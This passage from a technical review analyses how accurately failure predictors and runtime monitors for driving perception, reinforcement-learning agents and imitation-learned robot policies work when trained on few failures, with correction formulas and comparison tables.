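Suppose that only 2% of cases in use are failures and the behaviour model gives an output of 0.9. If that output is accurate for the training data, then 90 of every 100 training cases with this output are failures and 10 are safe. Failures make up 50% of the training data and 2% of use, so each training failure should count 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 times. Each safe case should count 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96 times. The 90 failures then count as 3.6 and the 10 safe cases as 19.6, and the corrected probability is

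3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 19.6) = 0.155,

or about 0.16. An output of 0.9 thus means roughly one chance in six. For an even chance of failure in use, the output has to reach 0.98.

The correction depends on the failure rate, which engineers may not know well. If the true rate is 0.5% instead of 2%, the same output of 0.9 means a 4% probability of failure. Engineers can estimate the rate by random sampling or with a method like that of Moss and colleagues, but not from a balanced archive.

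With more than two categories, the correction can change which one is most likely. Suppose a behaviour model trained on a balanced archive of lens flares gives 0.6 to general object loss, 0.3 to pedestrian loss and 0.1 to coping. Among random flares on Waymo images, these outcomes occur in the ratio 1:7:55. Multiplying each output by that outcome's share and rescaling gives 7%, 26% and 67%, so coping is now the most likely outcome. An engineer might still want an alarm, since a one-in-three chance of missing objects is high, but should base that decision on the one-in-three figure rather than the 0.6.

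This correction is exact only if the mix of cases within each group, failures and safe cases, matches the mix in use. If engineers drew the archived failures at random from all failures in use, and the safe cases at random from all safe cases, only the ratio of failures to safe cases would be wrong. Novelty search also changes the mix within each group, because it is designed to favour contexts unlike those it already has.

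The table shows how much this can matter, using invented numbers for 10,000 cases in use and a balanced archive of 200 contexts. For simplicity, the behaviour model distinguishes only between large and small raindrops.

| | Large drops | Small drops |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in use (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Safe cases in use (9,800) | 490 | 9,310 |
| True probability of failure | 27% | 0.2% |
| Archived failures (100) | 60 | 40 |
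| Archived safe contexts (100) | 40 | 60 |
| Model's output | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Output after correction | 3% | 1.3% |

In use, large drops cause nine out of ten failures. Small harmful drops and large harmless ones are much more common in the archive than on the road, because they add variety. After the correction, the predicted probability is about nine times too low for large drops and about six times too high for small ones. With 100 failures and 100 safe cases drawn at random from use, the same correction would have given 27% for large drops and 0.2% for small ones.

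A behaviour model that estimates a drop's exact size and position would be less affected, because when the context determines the outcome, the correct probability is close to 0 or 1 whatever the mix. Errors arise when the model cannot distinguish similar contexts, or when the same drop hides a pedestrian on one street but not on another.

If engineers know how likely the search was to choose each context, they can weight each one by its likelihood in use divided by its likelihood of being chosen. Moss and colleagues do this for systems that can respond differently to the same context. Enlil's candidates are derived from earlier ones over many rounds of selection, so their probabilities of being chosen are unknown. The practical remedy is to set aside a random sample from the conditions of use and check how often the system fails at each level of the model's output. At a failure rate of 2%,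 a sample of 1,000 runs contains about 20 failures.

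## Fitting the predictor and the accuracy it reaches

Once the archive is complete, engineers can train the behaviour model. Image-classification networks usually learn from many thousands of labelled pictures, so a network trained on one of Langford's smallest archives, which has 300 contexts, has to learn more from each context.

### From image to context to category

Enlil's network has four parts, and each passes its result to the next.

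1. Interference isolation separates the disturbance from the rest of the picture, for example the raindrop from the street behind it.
2. Feature extraction condenses the isolated disturbance into a list of numbers. This part is a ResNet, a common type of image network.
3. Context regression turns that list into an estimate of the context, such as a raindrop's four numbers.
4. Behaviour classification takes only those estimates and gives each category a probability.

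Training starts at the end of this chain. Enlil first trains the fourth part alone to predict the category. It then freezes that part and trains the whole network to estimate the context by minimizing the mean squared difference between the estimated and true values. On every pass through the archive, Enlil picks a new random street image for each context and adds the disturbance to it, so a hundred passes over 300 contexts produce up to 30,000 different pictures.

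Langford separates the stages so that the category labels do not directly influence which features the network extracts. The features then relate more closely to the weather in the image.

This design should help when examples are few for two further reasons. First, the scarce category labels train only a small part of the network. With four inputs, three outputs and, say, 64 units in between, the fourth part has about 500 adjustable weights, whereas even a small ResNet has hundreds of thousands. Second, the simulator sets the drop's size and position, so the context labels are known without running the object detector. Engineers could add any number of drops to street images and train the first three parts on them. Enlil doesn't do this and uses only the archived contexts in both stages.

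A drawback of the design is that the second stage penalizes an error in blur as much as an equal error in radius, even if only the radius decides whether the detector fails. A small error in the estimated radius can also move a drop across the boundary between two categories. Langford did not compare Enlil with a network that predicts the category directly from the image, so the benefit of estimating the context first is untested here.

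### Accuracy with 300, 600 and 1,200 contexts

Langford trained behaviour models on Enlil's archives and on random archives of the same size, then tested them on separate images with randomly chosen weather. The table gives the mean accuracy over the three categories, in per cent. A model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 33.3%. The two rows of averages were calculated from the other figures.

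| Condition | Enlil 300 | Enlil 600 | Enlil 1,200 | Random 300 | Random 600 | Random 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 73.1 | 87.1 | 88.3 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| KITTI, lens flare | 73.6 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 42.7 | 47.7 | 70.0 |
| KITTI, raindrop | 82.6 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 57.6 |
| **KITTI, average** | 73.1 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
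| Waymo, fog | 82.1 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 79.8 |
| Waymo, lens flare | 58.5 | 64.8 | 67.0 | 37.1 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Waymo, raindrop | 60.0 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 33.3 | 39.5 | 63.3 |
| Waymo, rainfall | 55.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| **Waymo, average** | 63.9 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 49.4 | 52.4 | 61.0 |

The most extreme result came from training on 300 random raindrops on Waymo images. The model labelled 99.9% of the harmless drops correctly but recognized none of the harmful ones, so it had learned to predict almost every time that the detector would still work.

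Most of Enlil's improvement comes with the first doubling of the archive. Going from 300 to 600 contexts adds five to six percentage points on average, and going from 600 to 1,200 adds about one and a half. On KITTI, fog accounts for most of the first gain. With 300 contexts the model recognized 34% of the fog that hid mainly pedestrians, and with 600 it recognized 89%. Langford averaged the results over several runs but did not report their spread, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

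#### Comparing at equal numbers of runs

Enlil tried between 438 and 610 contexts to fill an archive of 300, so a fairer comparison is with 600 random contexts. Enlil is still ahead in all eight rows, although by only 0.2 points on Waymo fog. In seven of the eight rows, Enlil's archive of 300 also gave better results than 1,200 random contexts. The exception is raindrop on Waymo images, where Enlil reached 60.0% and the random contexts reached 63.3%.

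This advantage could come from the balance of Enlil's archives, their diversity, or both. On Waymo fog, random sampling produced fairly balanced contexts, in a ratio of 4:2:1, and the two methods tied at 300 contexts. So balance may account for much of the benefit, at least in small archives.

Engineers can partly correct an unbalanced archive without running any search, by giving examples from rare categories more weight in training. A common formula is

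weight of a category = total examples ÷ (number of categories × examples in that category).

A random archive of 1,200 lens flares on Waymo images contains about 20 that cause a general loss of objects, 163 that hide mainly pedestrians and 1,017 harmless ones. The formula gives each flare in these categories a weight of about 20, 2.5 and 0.4 respectively, so that each category has the same total weight. Langford does not describe a random baseline with such weights. Weighting would probably have narrowed the gap, but the 20 flares that cause a general loss would still cover only 20 points in the range of possible flares.

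### What more data did not mend

Accuracy varies widely between categories, which the averages don't show. The next table shows how often, in per cent, Enlil's models were right about each category with 1,200 contexts, and how many numbers describe each condition.

| Condition | Numbers in the context | Objects lost in general | Mainly pedestrians lost | Detector copes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 2 | 98.5 | 90.1 | 76.4 |
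| KITTI, lens flare | 7 | 85.0 | 75.3 | 84.5 |
| KITTI, raindrop | 4 | 89.3 | 79.2 | 88.3 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 4 | 89.7 | 73.3 | 27.3 |
| Waymo, fog | 2 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 76.4 |
| Waymo, lens flare | 7 | 80.4 | 40.3 | 80.3 |
| Waymo, raindrop | 4 | 77.0 | 52.8 | 88.4 |
| Waymo, rainfall | 4 | 82.1 | 60.7 | 36.0 |

For rainfall on KITTI images, the model correctly classified only 27.3% of harmless contexts and put the rest into one of the two failure categories. It had correctly classified 26.5% with 300 contexts, so quadrupling the archive made almost no difference.

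The two accuracies for lighter damage, 73.3% for rain that hides mainly pedestrians and 27.3% for harmless rain, add up to about 100%, as they do at the two smaller archive sizes. A model that could not tell the two kinds of rain apart, and labelled about 73% of each as hiding mainly pedestrians, would produce these figures. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Langford gives no confusion matrix, a table showing how often a model mistakes each category for each of the others.

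A 1% loss of pedestrians separates these two categories, but a loss that small is hard to measure reliably, so some of the labels may be wrong. The description of rainfall may also be a problem, because one of its four numbers is a random seed between 0 and 100 that determines where the streaks fall. Even adjacent seeds such as 41 and 42 produce unrelated patterns, so the network can hardly estimate the seed from the image, yet the second training stage penalizes it for getting the seed wrong. More examples would fix neither problem. Engineers would have to measure the pedestrian loss on more images and leave the seed out of the context.

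Apart from rainfall, accuracy falls as the number of quantities rises. On both image collections, the models did best on fog, with two numbers, then on raindrops with four, then on lens flares with seven. Three conditions are too few to establish a rule, but geometry gives a reason to expect one. If *n* contexts are spread evenly over *d* quantities, the spacing between neighbours, as a share of each quantity's range, is roughly

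spacing ≈ 1 ÷ *n*^(1/*d*).

With 1,200 contexts, the spacing between neighbours is 3% of the range for fog, which has two quantities, 17% for raindrops, which have four, and 36% for lens flares, which have seven. Halving the spacing takes 4 times as many contexts for fog, 16 times as many for raindrops and 128 times as many for lens flares. A model can still predict well with wide spacing if the outcome changes smoothly or depends mainly on a few of the quantities, but it has no data on how the boundary of failure bends between neighbours.

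### How many alarms would be right

Most of a model's alarms may be false even if it classifies 80% of harmless contexts correctly. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

Take lens flares on Waymo images. In a random sample of this size, the three categories occurred in a ratio of 1:8:50, so 5,900 random flares include about 100 that make the detector lose objects in general, 800 that hide mainly pedestrians and 5,000 harmless ones. Enlil's model with 1,200 contexts is right about 80.3% of the harmless flares and raises a false alarm for the other 19.7%, or 985 flares. Even if it raised an alarm for all 900 harmful flares, its precision would be

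900 ÷ (900 + 985) = 48%.

The model correctly assigned 80.4% of the first category and 40.3% of the second, about 403 flares. It may have put the other 497 in the wrong failure category, which would still set off an alarm, or labelled them harmless. If it labelled them all harmless, its precision is 29% and it misses 55% of harmful flares. Without a confusion matrix, we can't tell where the miss rate falls between zero and 55%.

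By contrast, the model trained on 1,200 random flares raises only about 40 false alarms for the 5,000 harmless flares, but it may miss up to 91% of the harmful ones. Between 67% and 96% of its alarms are right. Its overall accuracy on these 5,900 flares would be 85%, compared with 75% for Enlil's model. Each model picks the most likely category, and a different alarm threshold would change both its misses and its false alarms. A full comparison would have to set the thresholds so that both models raise the same number of false alarms, then count the misses.

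Alarms would be right more often in the running example, between 56% and 68% of the time for raindrops on Waymo images and about 80% of the time for raindrops on KITTI images. These figures assume that every image has a drop on it. Langford reports no false-alarm rate for clear images, which would matter greatly on the road. If one image in ten had a drop and the monitor raised a false alarm on 2% of the clear ones, the best possible precision on Waymo images would fall from 68% to 42%.

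The choice of test conditions can hide a high false-alarm rate. On KITTI images, the model raises an alarm for 73% of harmless rain. But about 95% of the random rainfall in that test caused failures, so at least 96% of alarms would be correct. If 90% of rain showers on a road were harmless, at most 13% of alarms would be correct.

### Predicting the failures of trained agents

Langford used only one kind of network, so those results can't show whether another kind of model would need fewer examples. Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a driving program learns by trial and error and is rewarded for doing well, offers a comparison. To test a trained agent with less effort, researchers fit surrogate models that predict from the starting conditions whether it will fail. The last step of Enlil's network does much the same task.

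Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, took their examples from the agents' training. An agent fails often while it learns, and the training log records every attempt, so the examples require no extra simulation. One agent parked a car, one kept a humanoid robot walking, and one drove a car around a track using its camera. The context has 24 numbers for parking (including which of 20 spaces are occupied), 47 for the humanoid, and 24 for driving.

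Biagiola and Tonella dropped the earliest part of each log because an agent's failures early in training reveal little about the finished agent. Removing the first 30% left between 194 and 270 failures per task. They trained a small neural network on the logs, using the weighting formula above to compensate for the rarity of failures, and tuned how much of each log to drop. The results on data kept out of training were as follows.

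| Task | Share of predicted failures that were right | Share of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 25% | 12% |

As a runtime monitor, the parking model would miss 83% of failures, and three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Biagiola and Tonella favoured precision over finding every failure because they needed the model only to guide a search. A search can use a poor predictor, since it simulates only the contexts with the highest scores and discards those that don't produce failures. Their search found 50% more failures than an earlier method that generated many random contexts and picked the one with the highest predicted risk. So a surrogate that is useful for finding failures may be far too inaccurate for raising alarms, even when trained on about 200 failures.

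#### Failures that no longer happen

Many failures in old training logs are misleading because the finished agent succeeds in the same contexts. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, reran the logged contexts from the same three tasks with the finished agents. For parking, only 2% of the labels changed, but 71 of the roughly 118 recorded failures (about 60%) became successes. The share of failures that became successes was similar for the humanoid and about 38% for driving.

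For those last two tasks, hundreds of contexts also changed from success to failure, which an improving agent does not explain. Biagiola and Tonella note that both simulators are non-deterministic, so the same context can end differently each time. They therefore ran each tested context ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. When outcomes vary like this, no model can predict every run from the context alone, however many examples it has.

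This affects how engineers should count failures. An archive of 100 failures from an earlier version of a parking system might contain only 40 that still occur. Rerunning all 100 contexts would take far less work than finding new failures by random sampling.

### Which type of model suits few failures

Xu and colleagues compared six surrogates on the same data. The table gives each surrogate's area under the precision–recall curve, in per cent, measured against the outcomes of the finished agents. This area is roughly the average precision as the alarm threshold falls from its strictest setting to one that catches every failure. A random ranking of contexts has an area equal to the failure rate. The training failure counts were calculated from the log sizes and how the researchers split the logs.

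| Model | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training failures, about | 90 | 570 | 450 |
| Random ranking | 1.4 | 6.6 | 12.8 |
| Neural network predicting a margin | 3.0 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| Radial basis function network | 3.9 | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Gaussian process | 4.8 | 14.8 | 24.7 |
| Polynomial | 4.9 | 17.7 | 30.4 |
| Neural network classifier | 6.1 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| World model | 12.0 | 19.8 | 42.2 |

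The polynomial, one of the simplest of the five models that see only the context, did best on two tasks. It combines the context's numbers in powers and products up to the second or third degree. The neural network classifier was slightly ahead on parking, but each parking test set held only about 26 recorded failures, and the scores varied so much between splits that the models' order on that task means little. Xu and colleagues also report that in a later comparison of five such surrogates on the same tasks, the best type depended on the task.

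#### Models that compare distances

The Gaussian process, often the first choice for small datasets, did not stand out in this comparison. The versions tested used only 2,000 or 3,000 of the logged contexts, probably to keep fitting fast. Its main strength is estimating the uncertainty of its predictions, which matters more for choosing the next run than for ranking contexts by risk.

Nearest neighbours is a simpler method that predicts a new context's outcome as the most common one among the closest archived contexts. It needs no training and would make a sensible first baseline for the raindrop case, which has four numbers. The comparison left it out but included a radial basis function network, which also predicts from distances, measured to a set of reference points. The wide spacing described above is a problem for all three methods. With 24 quantities, even 5,000 evenly spread contexts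 would be about 70% of each quantity's range apart, so few contexts have a close neighbour.

#### Margins, boosted trees and Bayesian models

Predicting a margin should help most when failures are few, and Biagiola and Tonella switched to it in an experiment where only 17 parking failures and 13 driving failures remained. In the comparison above, however, the margin model scored lowest on all three tasks, which may be due to the choice of margin. For parking, Biagiola and Tonella used the length of the attempt because a long attempt suggests that the car is struggling, but an attempt is also short when the car quickly hits a parked vehicle. The comparison also had at least 90 training failures per task, so it doesn't show which approach works better with 15.

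Boosted trees are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and they often do well on tables of numbers. The evidence for them here is Ramai's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which reports a precision of 44% on the parking task, compared with 10% for the neural network of Biagiola and Tonella. The thesis lists duplicating the failures as a step before splitting the data into training and test sets. If Ramai followed that order, copies of the same failure could have ended up in both sets, which would inflate the result. Boosted trees are quick to train and worth trying, but this result needs repeating.

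*Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a second Delft bachelor's thesis, tested a Bayesian neural network, which replaces each weight with a range of plausible values. The Bayesian network had higher precision than the ordinary network, 19% compared with 11%, but found 31% of failures instead of 48%. Raising the ordinary network's alarm threshold could have had a similar effect. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which covers all thresholds, was almost the same for both models (0.703 and 0.697, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation). Montero González also chose the final version partly by its test results, which tends to make a model look better than it is.

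The baseline's measured precision varies between studies, so comparing figures across them is risky. Biagiola and Tonella measured a precision of 24% for their parking network, while the two theses measured 10% and 11%. The theses also found that it caught more failures than Biagiola and Tonella did, so differences in the test data or the alarm threshold may explain the gap.

Despite the similar name, a Bayesian network is a different kind of model, a diagram of which quantities affect which, with a table of probabilities for each. If engineers divide each of a raindrop's four numbers into three levels and connect all of them directly to the outcome, the outcome's table has 81 entries, and 300 contexts provide fewer than four examples per entry on average. They can shrink the table by adding an intermediate quantity, such as the share of the road that the drop hides, but the network's accuracy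 then depends on how well they understand the way the drop causes failures. None of these studies tested a Bayesian network.

#### Learning from the whole run

The most accurate surrogate in the comparison was the world model, which predicts how a situation develops step by step. Xu and colleagues trained it on everything in the logs, including what the agent observed and did at each step, rather than on the outcome alone. A run can contain hundreds of steps, so it can provide hundreds of examples of how the agent and its surroundings behave, but only one example of success or failure.

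To score a new context, the model generates several possible runs. At each step it predicts the agent's action, the next state, the probability that the run ends there, and the probability that such an ending would be a failure. The score for one generated run is

score = sum over all steps of (probability of ending at that step × predicted probability of failure at that step).

If a run has a 10% chance of ending at step 40, where the predicted failure probability is 0.9, and otherwise ends at step 60, where it is 0.2, its score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The final score is the average over the generated runs.

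Xu and colleagues tested whether generating the runs was what helped. They kept the trained model but used a simple classifier to predict failure directly from the model's internal description of the context. Measured against the original log labels, the driving score fell from 39.3 to 17.7 and the parking score from 15.6 to 12.1. The humanoid score hardly changed, probably because the starting position of the humanoid's joints largely determines whether it falls. These results suggest that predicting something between the context and the outcome can help when failures are few, if the outcome depends on how the run unfolds. Enlil's context estimate has not yet been tested in this way.

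The world model's scores can't be used directly as probabilities, because Xu and colleagues trained it with extra copies of failed runs. They use only the order of the scores. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), which extends Biagiola and Tonella's method to look for more varied failures, describes such a surrogate's output as an estimated probability of failure. If failures were weighted or duplicated in training, that description is accurate only after the output is corrected for the true failure rate.

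#### Averaging several models

Engineers can also improve a predictor without any new runs by training it several times and averaging the results. Each model trained on a small dataset makes somewhat different errors, and averaging cancels part of them. Xu and colleagues ranked 3,000 random contexts by predicted risk, simulated the top 50 and counted failures that were not already in the logs. For the humanoid, this turned up an average of 12.7 new failures with a single world model and 21.5 with ten averaged together. The neural network classifier improved less, from 11.6 to 14.3. Training ten models takes ten times as long, or about ten hours instead of one for the driving world model.

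## Predicting failures of robot policies and language models from few runs

Most of the predictors described so far start from a context that an engineer can write down as a list of numbers, such as the four that describe a raindrop or the 24 that describe a parking task. A robot folding a towel has no such list, because a towel can crumple in too many ways. Monitors for such robots instead use camera images, the robots' planned movements, or the internal state of the networks that control them.

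The robots in this section learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, and a neural network called a policy learns to turn camera images and joint positions into movements. The policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. Such policies fail much more often than a driving system fit for the road. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of general-purpose policies at 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on unfamiliar ones. Failures are therefore often easy to collect, but runs take a lot of work, because someone has to watch the robot and put everything back in place afterwards.

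Researchers build failure monitors from few runs in three main ways. Some train the monitor only on successful runs and treat departures from them as warnings. Some train it on failures from other tasks. Others have it predict where the robot's next movements will lead.

### Learning only from successful runs

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a monitor that needs no examples of failure for training. Its most reliable version is logpZO.

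1. It takes the camera images and joint positions from the human demonstrations and condenses each moment into a list of numbers, called an observation.
2. It trains a network to turn these observations into random noise from a standard normal distribution.
3. While the robot works, the network converts each new observation in one step. A familiar observation comes out looking like ordinary noise, and an unfamiliar one usually does not.
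4. The score is the sum of the squared outputs, z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d², where d is the length of the list.
5. The alarm threshold changes over the course of the run. At each moment it is the average score of successful runs plus a margin, wide enough that about 95% of successful runs should stay below it from start to finish.

For towel folding, the list has 4,176 numbers. If the network fitted perfectly, a familiar observation would score about 4,176, give or take 90, so a score of 5,000 would be a clear warning.

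The demonstrations train the score, but setting the thresholds requires successful runs by the robot itself. In simulation, Xu and colleagues used 747 to 989 such runs per task for one type of policy and 97 to 124 for a slower type. For a real two-armed robot folding a towel, they used 30.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots when the best version was chosen for each setting. These averages somewhat overstate what an engineer would get, because the engineer would have to choose a version beforehand. LogpZO ranked in the top three of nine scores in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

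Some of the real-robot results also depend on very few failures. Under normal conditions, the towel-folding policy failed in only two of 50 runs. Catching one of those failures instead of both lowers the balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

A monitor trained only on successful runs is less reliable when conditions change but the robot can still do the task. Xu and colleagues started some runs with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula beside it, a setup the robot had never encountered. Most versions of the monitor did worse with thresholds set from normal runs, and some raised an alarm in nearly every run, including the successful ones. Setting new thresholds from 17 successful runs under the changed conditions helped, but this requires knowing about the change and collecting runs for it. The successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have reflected a real loss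 of quality.

#### When plans disagree with each other

STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), which Agia and colleagues published in 2024, monitors the robot's plans instead of its surroundings. At every planning step, the policy generates many possible plans (256 in the original version). STAC compares them with the plans from the previous step over the period that both cover. The two sets differ if the policy keeps changing its plan. STAC adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful runs.

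STAC needs no training, but drawing so many plans takes time. In Xu and colleagues' tests, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO. Its alarms also came late. On a task where the robot had to put a square nut on a peg, STAC's average detection time was 352 steps, while successful runs took 151 steps on average.

The late alarms result from adding up the differences. The total grows with time, and failed runs usually last longer because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. A monitor can therefore appear accurate just by measuring how long the run has lasted. Gu and colleagues point out that in one popular simulator, which stops as soon as the robot succeeds, run length alone would separate failures from successes perfectly, so they compared all runs of a task at the same length.

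#### Requiring two warning signs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that is meant to avoid false alarms about unfamiliar but harmless scenes. It raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation (RND). One network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. It was not trained on unfamiliar scenes, so its outputs there differ more from the first network's.

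To measure uncertainty, FIPER draws a batch of plans, divides the space around the robot's hand into cells, and counts how many plans put the hand in each cell at a given step. It then calculates the entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁ is the share of plans in the first cell, and so on. Suppose there are eight plans. If all of them fall in one cell, the entropy is 0. If four pass to the left of an obstacle and four to the right, it is 1, and if each falls in its own cell, it is 3. The variance of the plans would be a poor substitute, because it is large for the left-or-right case even though both routes are fine.

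FIPER adds up each measure over a short recent period, so a brief anomaly does not set off an alarm. Römer and colleagues used the same successful runs to train the second network and to set the thresholds, with 50 runs per simulated task and only 10 per real task. The mathematical limit on false alarms strictly holds only if training and threshold-setting use separate runs.

With the best-scoring thresholds, FIPER caught 91% of failures on average over five tasks but raised a false alarm in 35% of successful runs. Those thresholds have no mathematical limit on false alarms. Using a type of threshold with such a limit lowered false alarms to 16% but caught only 72% of failures. Even 16% is above the target of 1–10%, probably because most test runs had altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size.

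Balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. The chair test had 20 runs, about seven of which failed. For both FIPER and its competitors, Römer and colleagues chose the length of the recent period and the type of threshold based on results across these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat high.

### Learning from failures on other tasks

A vision-language-action model is a single policy that performs many tasks by following written instructions, such as "close the drawer". Collecting failures for every possible instruction is impractical, so Gu and colleagues trained a monitor, also called SAFE, on some tasks and tested it on others.

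1. They run the policy on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong.
2. At every step, they record the policy's internal features, a long list of numbers from its last layer.
3. A small network with two layers turns each list into a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the sum of these numbers so far.
4. Training raises the scores of failed runs and lowers those of successful ones.
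5. Successful runs on the training tasks, kept out of training, set the alarm threshold. The monitor then goes to work on new tasks without further training.

The method relies on the policy's features being similar across failures on different tasks. In one simulated experiment, the features moved into the same region when the policy began to fail, whatever the task, often because its movements had become unstable and the arm had ended up in an odd position.

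That experiment used ten tasks with 50 runs each and reserved three of the tasks for testing, which left 210 runs for training and 140 for choosing settings and thresholds. One policy, OpenVLA, succeeded in 54% of runs, so its monitor had about 97 failures to learn from among the 210 training runs. Another, π₀, succeeded in 85%, so its monitor had about 31.

Gu and colleagues measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. On the three new tasks, the small network scored 73.5% for OpenVLA and 73.3% for π₀. Having three times as many failures made no visible difference to the score, although the policies also differ in other ways.

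SAFE scored an average of 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones across four simulated settings. A nearest-neighbour method, which only measured the distance to the closest features from successful and failed runs, scored 74% on new tasks, so it is a strong baseline here as well.

Transfer to new tasks was much weaker on a real robot. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, 780 runs in all, and held back three tasks for testing. No method scored above 64% on the new tasks. One nearest-neighbour method fell from 80% on familiar tasks to 60% on new ones. Failed and successful runs no longer formed clearly separate groups, and Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were too varied for their failures to have much in common.

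In three of five settings, SAFE also raised more false alarms on new tasks than its thresholds should have allowed. A person could correct this with successful runs of the new task, but the monitor would then not work on that task until those runs had been collected.

### Predicting where the next movements will lead

*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, ReAP, that evaluates a planned movement before the robot makes it, because a scene can look normal just before the robot knocks over a cup. ReAP combines a detector for the current scene with a predictor for the scene that will follow.

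1. An existing image network turns the camera images into features. A smaller network, trained on successful and failed runs, condenses these into 256 numbers and then into a risk between 0 and 1. This is the detector.
2. Liu and colleagues freeze the detector and train the predictor. It takes the current 256 numbers and the next few planned movements, usually ten, and predicts the 256 numbers that the detector will produce once the robot has made them.
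3. The last layer of the detector turns the predicted numbers into a future risk.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk exceeds its own threshold, which comes from successful runs.

Like the world model in *DreamTest*, the predictor gets many examples from each run, even a successful one. It relies partly on the planned movements, since its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from another run of the same task.

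The labels also help the detector learn from few runs. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run and rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed run, so the detector is not taught that the early, still normal moments of a failed run look dangerous. Replacing a constant target of 1 for failed runs with this rising target moved the average first alarm from 95% to 45% of the way through a failed run, with no additional runs. These averages count a missed failure as 100%.

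#### Misses and false alarms in simulation

In one simulated test with OpenVLA, 75 of 150 runs failed. The detector alone caught 45 of the failures and raised 14 false alarms in the 75 successful runs. Adding the predictor increased these counts to 62 and 21, for a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. The predictor added little for π₀. ReAP caught 51 of 60 failures, compared with 47 for the detector alone, and false alarms rose from two to three in 90 successful runs.

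The difference between the false-alarm rates, 28% for OpenVLA and 3% for π₀, would matter a lot in everyday use. Suppose a better policy failed in 5% of runs and the monitor's error rates stayed the same. About 13% of alarms would be correct at the OpenVLA rates, and about 57% at the π₀ rates.

ReAP's first alarm on a detected failure also came before the failure began, on average by 8% of the run's length for OpenVLA and 5% for π₀. FIPER's alarms on OpenVLA came an average of 49% of the run's length after the failure began. A vision-language model estimated when each failure began, so the start times are approximate, and the averages leave out failures that a monitor missed.

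#### Results on three real tasks

Liu and colleagues also compared monitors on a real two-armed robot. For folding cloth, they used 200 runs for training, 50 for choosing settings and 50 successful runs for setting thresholds. For stacking plates the numbers were 42, 22 and 20, and for picking up cubes they were 40, 23 and 20. Each test used 40 more runs, and they ran all the monitors on the same recordings.

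The table gives the results for six of the seven monitors, in per cent. The first figure in each cell is balanced accuracy. The second is time-weighted to give more credit for early alarms, so a failure caught 30% of the way through a run counts as 0.7 of a catch. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 50% on both measures.

| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
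| STAC | 61.3 / 54.2 | 72.1 / 59.9 | 54.6 / 51.8 |
| RND | 66.4 / 56.6 | 72.1 / 59.7 | 69.5 / 60.8 |
| LogpZO | 65.0 / 54.1 | 89.3 / 75.4 | 63.2 / 54.7 |
| FIPER | 51.3 / 50.8 | 75.9 / 67.1 | 80.0 / 66.8 |
| SAFE | 68.8 / 62.4 | 89.2 / 80.1 | 68.1 / 57.2 |
| ReAP | 71.3 / 60.3 | 90.0 / 81.8 | 80.0 / 71.8 |

ReAP had the highest balanced accuracy on two tasks and tied with FIPER on the third, but its leads were small. On plate stacking, it beat logpZO by 0.7 points. The policy succeeded in 75% of runs on that task, so a test of 40 runs would contain about ten failures, and catching one more would add five points to balanced accuracy. On the cloth task, ReAP beat SAFE by 2.5 points, about what one more correctly judged run would add, and SAFE did better on the time-weighted measure.

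The task affected accuracy more than the choice among the better monitors did. ReAP's balanced accuracy varied by 19 points between tasks, and FIPER's by 29. FIPER was close to guessing on cloth, even though Römer and colleagues had measured 85% for it on folding a rope into a pretzel shape. More training runs did not make up for a harder task, since ReAP did worst on cloth despite having about five times as many training runs for it as for plates.

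Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with the same rising targets as ReAP, which may have lowered SAFE's balanced accuracy. In simulation with OpenVLA, these targets made SAFE raise alarms much earlier but reduced its balanced accuracy from 80% to 69%. With its original targets, SAFE would have beaten ReAP's 77% in that setting, but its alarms would have come very late.

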